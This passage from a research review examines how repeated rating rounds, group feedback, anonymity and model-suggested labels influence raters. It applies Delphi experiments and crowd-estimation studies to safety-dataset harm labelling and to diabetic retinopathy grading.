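Here x is a rater's first rating, M is the panel's median, x′ is the second rating, and w is the fraction of the gap that the rater closes. The value of w is 0 if the rater keeps the first rating and 1 if the rater adopts the median.

If every rater follows this rule, the ratings converge but the median does not change. In a panel with an odd number of raters, the middle rater is already at M. Raters below M move up and raters above M move down, but none of them move past it, so M remains the median even if each rater has a different w. (With an even number, M can lie between two raters, and the median shifts a little if one of them moves further toward M than the other.) Dalkey made the point with the extreme case in which everybody moves to the median, so the ratings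 converge completely and the median stays the same. For the median to change, some raters have to cross it, or leave it if they started there.

In the earlier hypothetical example, five raters score the harmfulness of a chatbot answer about leftover rice 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. Suppose the right score under the dataset's policy is 7, and only the rater who gave the 8 knows about the toxin that survives reheating. In one version of the second round, the raters see the median of 3 and each moves halfway towards it (w = 0.5). In the other, the rater who gave the 8 keeps her score and explains about the toxin, and each of the others moves halfway towards her score. The table compares the results.

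| | First round | All move halfway to the median | Outlier holds firm and persuades the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 3, 3, 4, 8 | 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 5.5 | 5, 5.5, 5.5, 6, 8 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Mean | 4 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Average squared error of the raters | 13.4 | 13.35 | 2.1 |
| Squared error of the mean | 9 | 12.25 | 1 |

The last two rows are linked by an identity that holds for any set of ratings:

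squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how much the raters differ from one another. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean, so for a given average squared error, the group's mean is more accurate when its members disagree more. The squared error of the mean is the average squared error minus the variance, which is 13.4 − 4.4 = 9 in the first round and 13.35 − 1.1 = 12.25 after the ratings move towards the median.

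On average, the individual raters were almost as wrong after the drift as before. The one who started at 2 moved closer to 7, and those who started at 4 and 8 moved away from it. The group's mean became less accurate because the panel had lost most of the disagreement that had offset the low scores.

In the last column, the spread of the ratings falls by the same amount, from 2.1 to 1.05, but the squared error of the mean falls from 9 to 1 and the median rises from 3 to 5.5. The three raters who started at or below 3 all finished above it. An organiser who looked only at the spread could not distinguish between the two outcomes.

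The rule favours the majority whether or not the majority knows more, so drift toward the median can reduce error as well as increase it. If the right score had been 3, the same drift would have cut the squared error of the mean from 1 to 0.25.

Adding Dalkey's weaker force, the pull of the truth, gives a mixed result. Suppose each rater closes a tenth of the gap between their first rating and the right answer, as well as half the gap to the median. The ratings become 3, 3.4, 3.4, 3.8 and 5.4. The median improves from 3 to 3.4 because the two raters who started on it move up, but the mean still falls from 4 to 3.8. In this example, the mean improves only if the raters close more than a sixth of the gap to the truth.

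These calculations are a reason to use the median rather than the mean as the panel's answer, because pure drift can't move the median. Drift can still change a label if the labelling rule depends on the spread of ratings. Under the RAND/UCLA rule, for instance, a procedure classed as "uncertain" because the panel disagreed can become "inappropriate" once the outliers drift inwards, even if no one has changed sides.

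Gürçay and colleagues proposed that w, the fraction of the distance to the median that a student moves, depends on confidence. They asked each student how many of the others in the group would do worse on the question. If a student answers c in a group of n people, w is 1 − c/n. In a group of ten, a student who expects to do better than five others moves halfway to the median. One who expects to do better than all nine still moves a tenth of the way, so the model can't account for someone who doesn't move at all.

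Nobody in this model crosses the median, so the model can explain why individual students became more accurate but not why a group's median would. Gürçay and colleagues found that, on most questions, individual estimates were more accurate after discussion. If a dataset uses the median as its reference label, that kind of improvement would not change the label.

### Panels that received false feedback

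The most direct way to test how far people follow a panel is to show them false panel results. *Experiments in Delphi Methodology* (Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, 1975), a chapter in Linstone and Turoff's collection on the method, describes such a test with a class in transport planning. The 21 participants rated the importance of nine goals for a proposed road link on a nine-point scale, over four rounds. After the first round, the organisers showed them the true distribution of ratings for eight goals and an altered distribution, with a much lower mean, for the ninth, which was to keep building and operating costs low. They chose this goal because it mattered to the plan and the class seemed to agree about it. The participants received no written arguments with the false figures.

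In the next round, some people lowered their ratings towards the false mean. Scheibe and colleagues measured change by comparing the distributions of ratings in successive rounds. For the costs goal, the change was equivalent to 8 of the 21 people moving (38%), the largest change for any of the nine goals. The next largest was just over a quarter. The feedback after that round was genuine and showed the group closer to where it had really started. Most ratings then went back up.

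Scheibe and colleagues concluded that most respondents wanted to be closer to what they thought was the consensus. The return to the old ratings is consistent with that, but also with a more sensible kind of deference, in which people treat their colleagues' ratings as evidence and revise when the evidence changes. The return makes it unlikely that the class had found a reason to care less about costs, since ratings based on such a reason should have stayed down.

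The organisers also reported a lasting effect, because the mean rating for costs settled slightly below its original level, at 5.86 in the last round compared with 6.14 in the first. The evidence for this is thin, since the means for four of the eight goals with honest feedback moved by more over the same rounds. However, costs was the only one of the nine goals whose mean fell.

There is no correct answer to how much a road's cost should matter, so it is hard to say that the class should have known better. *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005) used a task with right answers. Panel members estimated the areas of irregular shapes, and all of them knew more than enough mathematics to reach a reasonable answer on their own. Tolon then gave them invented figures, presented as the group's response. Most members tended to move towards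 these figures, and further rounds strengthened the effect.

Tolon concluded that well-defined expertise in a subject is not enough to make someone a good Delphi panellist. The result is harder to explain as learning than the transport case, because a person who can calculate an area has less need of other people's estimates, although someone who has only judged the shape by eye may reasonably give them some weight. Anchoring and conformity would each produce a shift toward the false number, and the experiment can't separate them because that number was presented as the group's.

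The participants' confidence in their answers mostly rose over the rounds, even as the feedback misled them. If labelling panels behave the same way, asking raters how sure they are after the final round will not reveal which items the feedback misled them on.

Many safety labels are categories such as safe and unsafe, so a rater can't move partway towards the others and must either keep their label or switch. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports an experiment with a version of Delphi for such choices. People answered multiple-choice questions of logic and fact, saw only a summary of the group's answers, and could then revise their own. Social influence was substantial even though the experiment rewarded participants for admitting when they did not know.

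Raters can follow the majority and still become more accurate. In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that participants tended to move toward the majority view, and that those who received feedback, whether as statistics or as arguments, became more accurate than those who received none. Following the majority can improve accuracy if the majority is usually right, but it also leads raters to abandon correct answers when the majority is wrong. In a safety dataset, this would probably happen on items that need knowledge only one or two raters have, such as the one about rice. The accuracy experiments address whether the gains outweigh the losses.

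### Weaker numbers and better facts

Dalkey thought his groups had converged too much, since the spread of their answers had narrowed more than the gain in accuracy justified. He wanted members to move less toward the median and more toward the true answer. One idea was to replace the median with each member's own percentile, telling them, for example, that 90% of the group had given a lower answer. Members would still have a reason to reconsider, but they couldn't simply move to the median because they wouldn't know what it was.

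In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tested percentile feedback on twenty general-knowledge questions and found no improvement over showing the median and quartiles. This is evidence against the hope that hiding the group's answers would make groups more accurate, but it is weaker evidence about anchoring. A student told she is at the 90th percentile has no number to anchor on, but she still knows that her answer is higher than most of the group's, so conformity pressure remains.

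In the other half of the study, Dalkey and colleagues gave students a relevant fact along with the usual median and quartiles. The students changed more of their answers, and the increase in accuracy was statistically significant. Dalkey and colleagues suggested that a relevant fact gives people a stronger motive to revise. So a high rate of change between rounds is not in itself a warning sign, because it can reflect raters learning something new.

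The fact came from the experimenters, who knew it was relevant. In a labelling panel, it would have to come from a rater who knows about the toxin and writes it down, or from an organiser who looks it up. In his earlier experiments, Dalkey had found no benefit when members shared their own reasons, though he pointed out that these were only more opinions from people who did not know the answers.

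### Who moves

Scheibe and colleagues gave their class a questionnaire after the last round. Participants who ended up near the most common rating were strongly more likely to report difficulty in taking ideas from the feedback and in expressing their own. They were also less satisfied with the results. If they had moved because they learnt from the feedback, they should have found it more useful than others did. The pattern fits conformity pressure better, though with 21 people and many correlations it is only suggestive. Scheibe and colleagues worried that anonymity might make it easier to give in, because participants could change their ratings without changing their minds. Most of the feedback in their study consisted of charts of the ratings, with few written reasons, and they thought this kind was the most likely to force a temporary consensus.

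Personality may matter too. Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975) gave a dogmatism test to 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, and then used them as a Delphi panel. The questions covered almanac facts, schools, and values, including what American values ought to be in 1980. The most dogmatic students changed their answers most, though Mulgrave and Ducanis had expected them to change least. Among students whose answers on what values ought to be lay outside the middle half of the group, 72% of the dogmatic ones changed in the second round, compared with 59% of the least dogmatic. Among students inside the middle half, the figures were 13% and 7%.

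Mulgrave and Ducanis suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority, and that the group's median served as one when nothing better was available. Their figures include the number of changes but not the direction, so they are not direct evidence of a pull towards the median. Dalkey had mentioned some evidence that people hardly converge when stating personal values. The wording of the question might explain the contrast, since "What should American values be?" sounds as if it has an answer that others might know, unlike "How do you feel about this?" Raters could interpret an instruction to rate how harmful an answer is either way.

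Scheibe and colleagues found little relation between participants' confidence and changes in their answers in their class, though participants who thought they stood higher academically than their classmates marked more of their answers as highly confident. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue from a review of social psychology that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise, and that pressures towards consensus survive in Delphi although it was designed to remove them. Showing confidence scores beside anonymous ratings may therefore restore some of the influence of status that anonymity had removed.

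The number of opinions people see also affects whether they change their own. Bolger and colleagues varied the size of the group whose forecasts their participants saw. Participants were more likely to change their forecasts when the group was small or large than when it was intermediate in size, but group size had no effect on how much the changes improved the forecasts.

### What anonymity protects against

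Classic Delphi hides who gave which answer. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when people learn something about each other. Its task was content moderation, which is closer to safety labelling than almanac questions or road planning are. The participants, 432 American Democrats and Republicans, wrote notes adding context to misleading political posts, as X users do in Community Notes. Each participant first wrote a note alone, then talked with a partner in a chat window and agreed on a joint version. Some pairs had the same politics and some did not. Participants were told their partner's political affiliation in only half of the experiment's conditions.

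A panel of experts scored the notes for helpfulness from 0 to 10. They rated joint notes 0.76 points higher than individual ones when affiliations were hidden, but only 0.16 points higher when the partners knew them. Among raters recruited from the public, Democrats rated joint notes 0.45 points higher and Republicans 0.54 points higher when affiliations were hidden, but both average differences were slightly below zero when the partners knew them.

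Every participant wrote alone before writing with a partner, so some of the gain may have come from a second try. That can't explain the gap between the two conditions, because the order was the same in both. Hostility between opponents doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared in pairs who shared a party. Pairs who knew each other's politics lengthened their notes less, but the gap remained after Juncosa and colleagues controlled for length and the number of links. Their analysis of the chats found no significant difference in how much partners disagreed or gave way, so the mechanism is still unclear.

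The experiment is evidence that hiding affiliations can preserve the benefit of an exchange in a Delphi panel. It doesn't show that anonymity reduces drift towards a majority, because participants worked in pairs, which have no majority, and each pair had to agree on one text. It also suggests that removing names may not be enough. Other raters can learn a good deal about the author of a written reason that begins "As someone who has worked in law enforcement", and they may weigh the politics they infer as well as the argument.

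### Labels suggested by a model

In many labelling projects, a language model proposes a label for raters to accept or correct, which gives them an anchor before they have judged anything. The experts who labelled ASSEBench, for instance, saw a model's classification of each record before judging it themselves. The framework of Bolger and colleagues covers this case, since the information that prompts a revision can come from a statistical system or a chatbot as well as from a colleague.

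The same rule of movement applies, with the model's suggestion S in place of the median:

x = p + w(S − p)

Drawing raters towards a model's suggested rating is worse for the label than drawing them towards the group median in a Delphi round. When raters move towards their own median, it stays where it was, because it already lies in the middle of their answers. A model's suggestion can lie anywhere, so moving towards it can shift the median. Suppose five raters would have scored an answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the right score is 6, and the model suggests 2. If each rater closes half the gap, they record 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The median falls from 6 to 4, while the standard deviation halves from 1.4 to 0.7. The label is now wrong, and the raters appear to agree more than they would have without the suggestion.

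Hiring more raters doesn't correct for the influence of a model's suggestions, because the suggestions shift everyone's ratings in the same direction. If the developers then use the finished labels to grade the same model, its score will rise simply because the labels have moved closer to its answers.

A model's suggestion can be right, and it may reflect the toxin in rice when none of the raters knows about it. A rater who follows such a suggestion is learning. Conformity pressure may also be weaker than on a panel, since the suggestion doesn't come from a group of peers. But a rater who sees only the suggested label, like Tolon's mathematicians, has to decide how far to trust an answer without knowing the reason for it. Developers can measure how much their raters defer by including a few suggestions they know are wrong. If the raters in a Delphi panel see the model's suggestion before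 they first rate, developers lose the only record of what each person thought before anyone else's answer could affect it.

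## Do repeated rounds make judgements more accurate?

On questions with known answers, a second round with feedback often makes the group's answer slightly more accurate and almost always makes the individual answers much more alike. The gain in accuracy is less dependable than the early results suggested, so it still matters why raters change their ratings. Researchers can measure accuracy only when they know the right answer, so the evidence comes from almanac questions, photographs of sweets in jars and economic forecasts, and none of it comes from harm ratings.

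### The 1968 experiments

Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions from almanacs and statistical yearbooks. One question was how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough about related things to estimate them, and Dalkey thought experts giving opinions were in much the same position. Groups had 11 to 30 members and usually answered twenty questions.

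After the students had seen the median and quartiles and answered again, the group's median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, the same on 80 and further away on 51. In every group, at least as many medians improved as worsened. Of the medians that changed, 64% became more accurate, which is more than chance would explain, but the improvements were small.

Some of the gain could have come from thinking about the questions twice, so Dalkey had two groups answer again without feedback, one after a day and the other after half an hour. The table shows their results, along with those of a parallel group that got feedback and of people who discussed the questions.

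| Between the two sets of answers | Median more accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median and quartiles shown, all groups | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Nothing shown, one day | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Median and quartiles shown, parallel group | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Nothing shown, half an hour | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Discussion in twos and threes | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Rethinking alone produced no improvement. After feedback in a third round, the group that had waited half an hour did better on 9 questions and worse on 5, while the group that had waited a day did better on 6 and worse on 6. Dalkey wrote that the groups improved with feedback, but that is true only of the half-hour group. With only twenty questions per group, luck could produce differences of this size.

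The two comparisons with face-to-face discussion are also small. In one, ten graduate students worked in two groups of five, and each group discussed half of the questions and answered the other half by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the other, 23 people answered privately, saw the median and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in twos and threes. The second median was more accurate than the first on 8 questions and less accurate on 4. After the discussion, the median was more accurate than the first on 11 questions and less accurate on 9.

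Dalkey also cited R. M. Campbell's doctoral research, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices and the other groups on 2. In *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, OBrien (1978) objected that Campbell had handicapped the face-to-face groups by holding them to fixed meeting times and giving them no leader.

### Reasons did not help the students

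Dalkey found that sharing reasons between rounds did not make a group's answers more accurate, even though a labelling panel would hope to gain most from this exchange, because a reason can include a fact that a median can't. The experiment compared two groups. In one, students whose second-round answers lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to explain them, and everyone saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. The other group wrote reasons only in the third round, and nobody passed them on. In a separate experiment that also used reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that, but Dalkey had no comparison group and could not say whether the reasons caused the decline.

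These results are weak evidence about expert panels, because the students' reasons were themselves guesses. Accuracy improved when RAND's experimenters supplied a relevant fact in 1970, and it improved with both arguments and statistics in the 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl. So reasons can help, but there is little evidence that they help more than a median does.

How the organisers asked for estimates may have mattered more. In two of the 1968 experiments, Dalkey asked students for a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number. In the second, the median improved on 10 questions and worsened on only 1, the best result of the series. There was no control group, so this finding is tentative and needs follow-up.

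### Why accurate groups got worse

When a group's first median was already very close to the truth, the second round tended to move it away. This is mostly arithmetic, because a median gets closer to the truth only if it moves in the right direction and by less than twice its current error. Suppose the true answer is 1,000. A group whose median is 400 improves if its next median is between 400 and 1,600. A group whose median is 990 improves only if its next median is between 990 and 1,010, and almost any real change of opinion will take it outside that range.

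Luck probably adds to the effect. Some groups start close to the truth because their members' errors happen to cancel out, and those errors may no longer cancel once members revise their judgements.

Dalkey suggested skipping the second round on questions where the group's first answer was probably good. He identified these questions by the spread of the first answers, since average error rose steadily with it, and by the group's average confidence, with each student rating their own answer or competence from 1 to 5. On questions with an average rating of at least 3, the group was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.15 when the spread was narrow and about 2.6 when it was much wider.

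Confidence was useful only as an average. When Dalkey selected the most confident students to form a better panel, they were never more accurate than the whole group. For a given spread of answers, second-round answers were further from the truth than first-round answers, so the spread is a better guide to accuracy before feedback than after it.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

By 1974 there were several hundred Delphi studies, but few had tested whether the answers were right. Sackman compared the method with the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for tests and questionnaires. He found it fell short on almost everything, including how organisers chose questions and panellists and how they established reliability and validity. He wrote that vague questions produced ambiguous results and that panellists gave snap judgements on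 complicated issues. He called their agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also pointed to studies in which experts and lay people gave much the same answers.

His most serious objection was that nobody could trust the accuracy of Delphi results until organisers tied their questions to an outside criterion that others could check. Dalkey's experiments had one, but their participants were students answering questions from almanacs. Most of the applied studies, which used experts, had no such criterion.

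Sackman looked at about 150 studies but acknowledged that he had not compared Delphi systematically with rival methods. He described his conclusion that most Delphi results were probably unreliable and invalid as "suggested, but not proven". His recommendation that governments and companies stop using the method therefore seems stronger than his evidence.

In 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave an entire issue to responses to Sackman's critique. According to OBrien, Helmer completely rejected Sackman's criticisms, though he accepted that Delphi was open to many other criticisms and needed more research. In 1977 Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and claimed that experiments showed Delphi to be slightly better than other procedures. Brian Twiss thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support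 but that nobody could simply dismiss them, since RAND had published them.

OBrien reviewed the comparisons and found no consistent support for even Helmer's modest claim. Some experiments favoured Delphi. One that did not, by Gustafson and colleagues, had panellists read each other's written feedback while sitting in the same room, so it was a poor test of an anonymous method. OBrien also cited a comparison of eight expert forecasts of American national product with a simple rule that the next year's increase would match the last one. The experts' average error was 10 billion dollars and the rule's was 12 billion.

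The outside checks that Sackman wanted are still rare for forecasts. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that developers of advanced AI could borrow from other industries, seems to have found only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy. That study covered thirty years of forecasts about the mental health profession in the United States.

### Counting the comparisons

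Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Sixteen studies compared Delphi groups with "statistical groups", whose members answer separately and have their answers averaged. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in 2 and tied in 2. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and tied in 2. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

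If each study were a coin toss, a result at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would come up about 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. Delphi's advantage over averaging is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its advantage over discussion might be. These counts weight small and large improvements equally and leave out unpublished experiments. Delphi showed no advantage over other structured methods, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from features they share, such as having people think alone before hearing from others.

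Rowe and Wright warned against applying their count to Delphi in general, because the typical laboratory version differs from the method RAND devised in the panellists' relative expertise and the kind of feedback they get. In a real panel, one member may know far more than the others about a particular item and can explain their judgement. A group of students who see only a median has no such member and no way to share explanations. Rowe and Wright thought that a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better than the laboratory versions. Their count did not test this, and a labelling panel that gets only medians as feedback is close to the laboratory version.

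### Two experiments with opposite headlines

Two later experiments used larger samples and proper control groups, and reached conclusions that seem incompatible. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to agree with each other.

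The students' answers converged strongly with either kind of feedback but hardly converged without it. The students who got feedback also became more confident, although the group's error did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Convergence also made the range of answers a worse guide for decision-makers trying to see where the truth might lie. Lorenz and colleagues counted how many of the twelve answers were above the truth and how many were below it, and took the smaller number. That number is 6 if the truth is right in the middle and 0 if all the answers are too high or all are too low. Feedback lowered it by about one.

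Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported the opposite in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered three times. In "decentralised" groups, everyone saw the average answer of four others, and each person's answer counted towards four other people's averages. In "centralised" groups, 39 people saw only the same one person's answer. People in control groups saw no one else's answers.

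In the decentralised groups, the average error of the group's mean fell by about 11%, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with improvement in 12 of the 13 groups. The median improved too. The control groups' error barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, which supports Dalkey's finding that rethinking alone does little to improve a group's accuracy. The centralised groups followed the person at the centre. When that person's answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the average error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01.

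### What differed

The structure of the groups doesn't explain the conflict, because the Zurich groups were also decentralised, with everyone having an equal chance to influence the others. Whether people see a summary or every answer doesn't seem to matter much either. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that the two produced comparable gains in accuracy.

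The two papers' results differ less than their headline claims. Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that the group's error declined slightly, especially when students saw the average. They measured error on a logarithmic scale using the geometric mean, while Becker and colleagues used the ordinary mean and averaged each group's error over four or five tasks. A small improvement could therefore show up under one method but not the other.

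Some of the improvement in both experiments probably came from showing people a mean. When people guess large quantities, most guess too low and a few guess far too high, which puts the mean well above the median. When the students first estimated the length of the Swiss–Italian border, which is 734 kilometres, their answers had a median of 300 and a mean of 1,959. If everyone had then moved a quarter of the way towards the mean, the median would have risen to about 715, close to the true length, even though nobody had learned anything about the border. Moving a quarter of the way towards the median instead would have left the median at 300.

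Lorenz and colleagues attributed the slight improvement they found to skewed guesses. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the first answers fit this pattern in 21 of 24 cases where people estimated a count or a price, but in only 18 of 35 where they estimated a percentage. Skewed guesses can't explain all of the improvement, since the groups that estimated percentages improved too.

The other source of improvement was that people with better answers changed them less. Becker and colleagues found that, among people equally far from the average they saw, those further from the truth made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.25). Dalkey had found the same tendency in his students. It gives accurate people more influence without anyone having to identify them. Accuracy on one kind of picture barely predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.03 and 0.04), so these people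 were not all-round experts. They seem to have held firm when they happened to have a good answer.

### The larger test

If the gain from repeated rounds depends on accurate people holding firm, it should disappear when they don't. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, pooled the Zurich data with two earlier experiments in which people exchanged only numbers. The group's mean improved in 61% of cases. They then ran a new experiment with 4,000 people in groups of 20. They preregistered their hypotheses and chose questions on which the majority would be wrong about as often as right. Half the groups exchanged numbers over five rounds, as in a simple Delphi, and the other half talked in a chat room for three minutes.

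This time the mean improved in only 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers, which is not distinguishable from chance. Groups again tended to improve when their more accurate members were more stubborn, and to get worse when their less accurate members were. Feedback therefore has no fixed effect on accuracy. The favourable results in earlier experiments may be partly due to the experimenters' choice of questions.

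Discussion did no better overall, with 54% of groups improving, but its results were easier to predict. They depended on the share of people whose first answers lay on the same side of the mean as the truth, which the paper calls φ. Discussion improved the mean in 69% of groups when φ was above one half and in 40% when it was below. φ made much less difference for groups that exchanged numbers.

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* offers the explanation that one person tends to dominate a discussion. The people who sent the most messages pulled the group towards their own first answer, but they were hardly more accurate than anyone else. If the dominant person is effectively a random member of the group, the chance that they pull it in the right direction is φ.

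The earlier example of leftover rice shows how this could work on a safety panel. Five raters score an answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, and the right score is 7. The mean is 4, and only the rater who gave the 8 is on the same side of the mean as the right score, so φ is one fifth. If a random member dominates the discussion, the panel has a one in five chance of moving in the right direction. The chance is higher only if knowing about the toxin makes the rater who gave the 8 more persuasive or more willing to speak, an effect that did not appear with general-knowledge questions.

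The distribution of the first answers also matters. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When a few answers were far higher than the rest, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a plain average gave the high answers too much weight. Equal influence was better when the answers were more evenly distributed.

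The newest tests of whether exchange improves accuracy use language models instead of people. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of three models forecast 202 events whose outcomes are now known. Deliberation reduced a standard measure of forecasting error by about 4% when different models had the same information. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and deliberation brought their ratings closer to the human reviewers' verdicts. Those verdicts are expert judgements, like safety labels, but neither experiment tests how people respond to one another's reasons.

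### Which conditions hold for harm ratings

Equal influence is the easiest condition to meet, because an organiser can keep raters anonymous and show them only a summary as easily for harm ratings as for almanac questions.

The raters with the best judgement may not keep their first ratings, especially on items that need knowledge only one of them has. Organisers can test for this by including items with a known answer, such as a chemical claim or a clear case under the written policy, and checking whether raters who were right the first time revise less than the others. They can run the same test on real labels for some medical images, using a later biopsy or expert reading as the check.

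Feedback also can't remove an error that everybody shares. *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) cites earlier research which found that exchanging estimates at random does not reduce people's tendency to underestimate large numbers. Specialists with the same training could all underrate a harm, and another round would only bring their ratings closer together.

Harm ratings lack the skew that helped some of the experimental groups. On a scale from 1 to 9, no rating can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so showing raters the mean won't correct a median that is far too low. First-round harm ratings also tend to be more accurate than the groups' first estimates, because many items in a safety dataset are easy. If the first median is already the right score, a second round can only leave it unchanged or make it worse. Dalkey's suggestion to re-rate only the doubtful questions applies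 here. The spread of the first ratings can identify doubtful items, although it would miss items where all the raters agree on the wrong score.

Incentives also differ. Lorenz et al. and Becker et al. paid participants according to how close their answers were to the truth, which gave them a reason to ignore the group if they thought they knew better. A labelling project can't do this when the true label is unknown. If it rewards raters for agreeing with one another, or drops those who often disagree, it gives them a reason to follow the median.

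All of these experiments used questions with a right answer. Harm ratings are only partly like this, because they depend on values as well as facts. Lorenz and colleagues suspected that herding is even stronger on questions of opinion, but they could not test this because they had deliberately chosen questions with known answers.

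## What has happened when labels for machine learning were revised in rounds?

Makers of medical and text datasets have often asked raters to reconsider their labels after seeing other people's labels or reasons. This work is closer to safety labelling than the almanac experiments, because raters judge an item in front of them and can look at it again. Some raters were eye specialists, and others were crowd workers paid small sums for short online tasks. Most judged medical images or factual questions about a text, but in two projects they rated hostile or divisive comments.

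### What a majority vote misses in a photograph of the eye

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors screen for it with photographs of the back of the eye and grade each photograph as showing no disease or mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease. The smallest signs are microaneurysms, bulges in the vessels that can look like specks of dust on the lens.

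*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of combining three retina specialists' grades. The specialists first graded every photograph separately, which gave a majority vote. They then reviewed every photograph on which they had disagreed, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until all three accepted the same grade.

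The final grade differed from the majority vote on 113 of 1,813 photographs (6%). Adjudication raised 97 grades and lowered 16. The majority had seen no disease in 58 of the 125 photographs that the panel graded as mild. The majority vote had missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 photographs that the panel graded as moderate or worse disease, and the individual specialists had each missed between 18% and 26%.

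These figures are about what one would expect if one specialist often noticed a sign that the other two had missed, and then convinced them. On average, each specialist caught 77% of the moderate or worse cases. If their misses were independent, exactly one of the three would catch 12% of these cases (3 × 0.77 × 0.23²), and all three would miss only 1%. A vote loses the cases that only one person catches, but a discussion can recover them. Pressure to conform would have had the opposite effect, because the lone specialist would have given in. Another possible explanation is that doctors give higher grades in a discussion because none of them wants to be the one who dismissed a real lesion.

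Many of the errors involved details that a colleague could point to in the photograph. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' final grade on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed these and attributed 69 to missed microaneurysms, 39 to confusion between disease and marks made by the camera, and 30 to confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage.

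Other disagreements came from the definitions. The official scale did not make clear whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and many disputes ended once the specialists had agreed on finer boundaries. They also had to decide how close to the centre of the retina certain fatty deposits must be to count as a sign of macular oedema, a swelling that threatens sight. The limit was two optic disc widths for the photographs used to tune the model, but only one for those used to test it. The specialists reached full consensus on both sets, even though a deposit between one and two widths from the centre counted as a sign in the first set and not in the second.

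### How the labels changed the apparent progress of a model

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of a model against both sets of labels. Each score in the table is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen photograph with moderate or worse disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

| Reference label | Original model | Original model, sharper images | Full new model |
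|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated consensus of the same three | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The last set of changes to the model improved its score by 0.008 on the majority labels and by 0.026 on the adjudicated ones. A developer with only the majority labels might have thought those changes hardly worth making. Sharper images improved the score for detecting mild or worse disease by about 0.01 on the majority labels, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 on the adjudicated ones. A likely reason is that sharper images let the model detect microaneurysms that the majority had missed, and those detections counted as errors when scored against the majority labels.

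The benefit for training is less clear. The specialists adjudicated only 3,737 of the development photographs, and about 1.7 million others kept their ordinary grades. Krause and colleagues used the adjudicated set to choose settings such as image resolution. They credit it with substantial improvements, but they also enlarged the training data and changed the network, so it is hard to know how much the adjudicated labels contributed.

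Nobody checked the final grades against anything outside the panel. A case counted as "missed" if the three specialists later agreed it was there, so a specialist who wrongly persuaded the others that dust was a microaneurysm would have produced the same kind of figures. For macular oedema, Krause and colleagues recommend that future work use a better check, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section.

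### Do separate panels reach the same grades?

A second panel can at least show whether the result depends on who took part. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists adjudicated the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four worked remotely, and their specialists took turns reviewing the disputed photographs until they resolved their disagreements.

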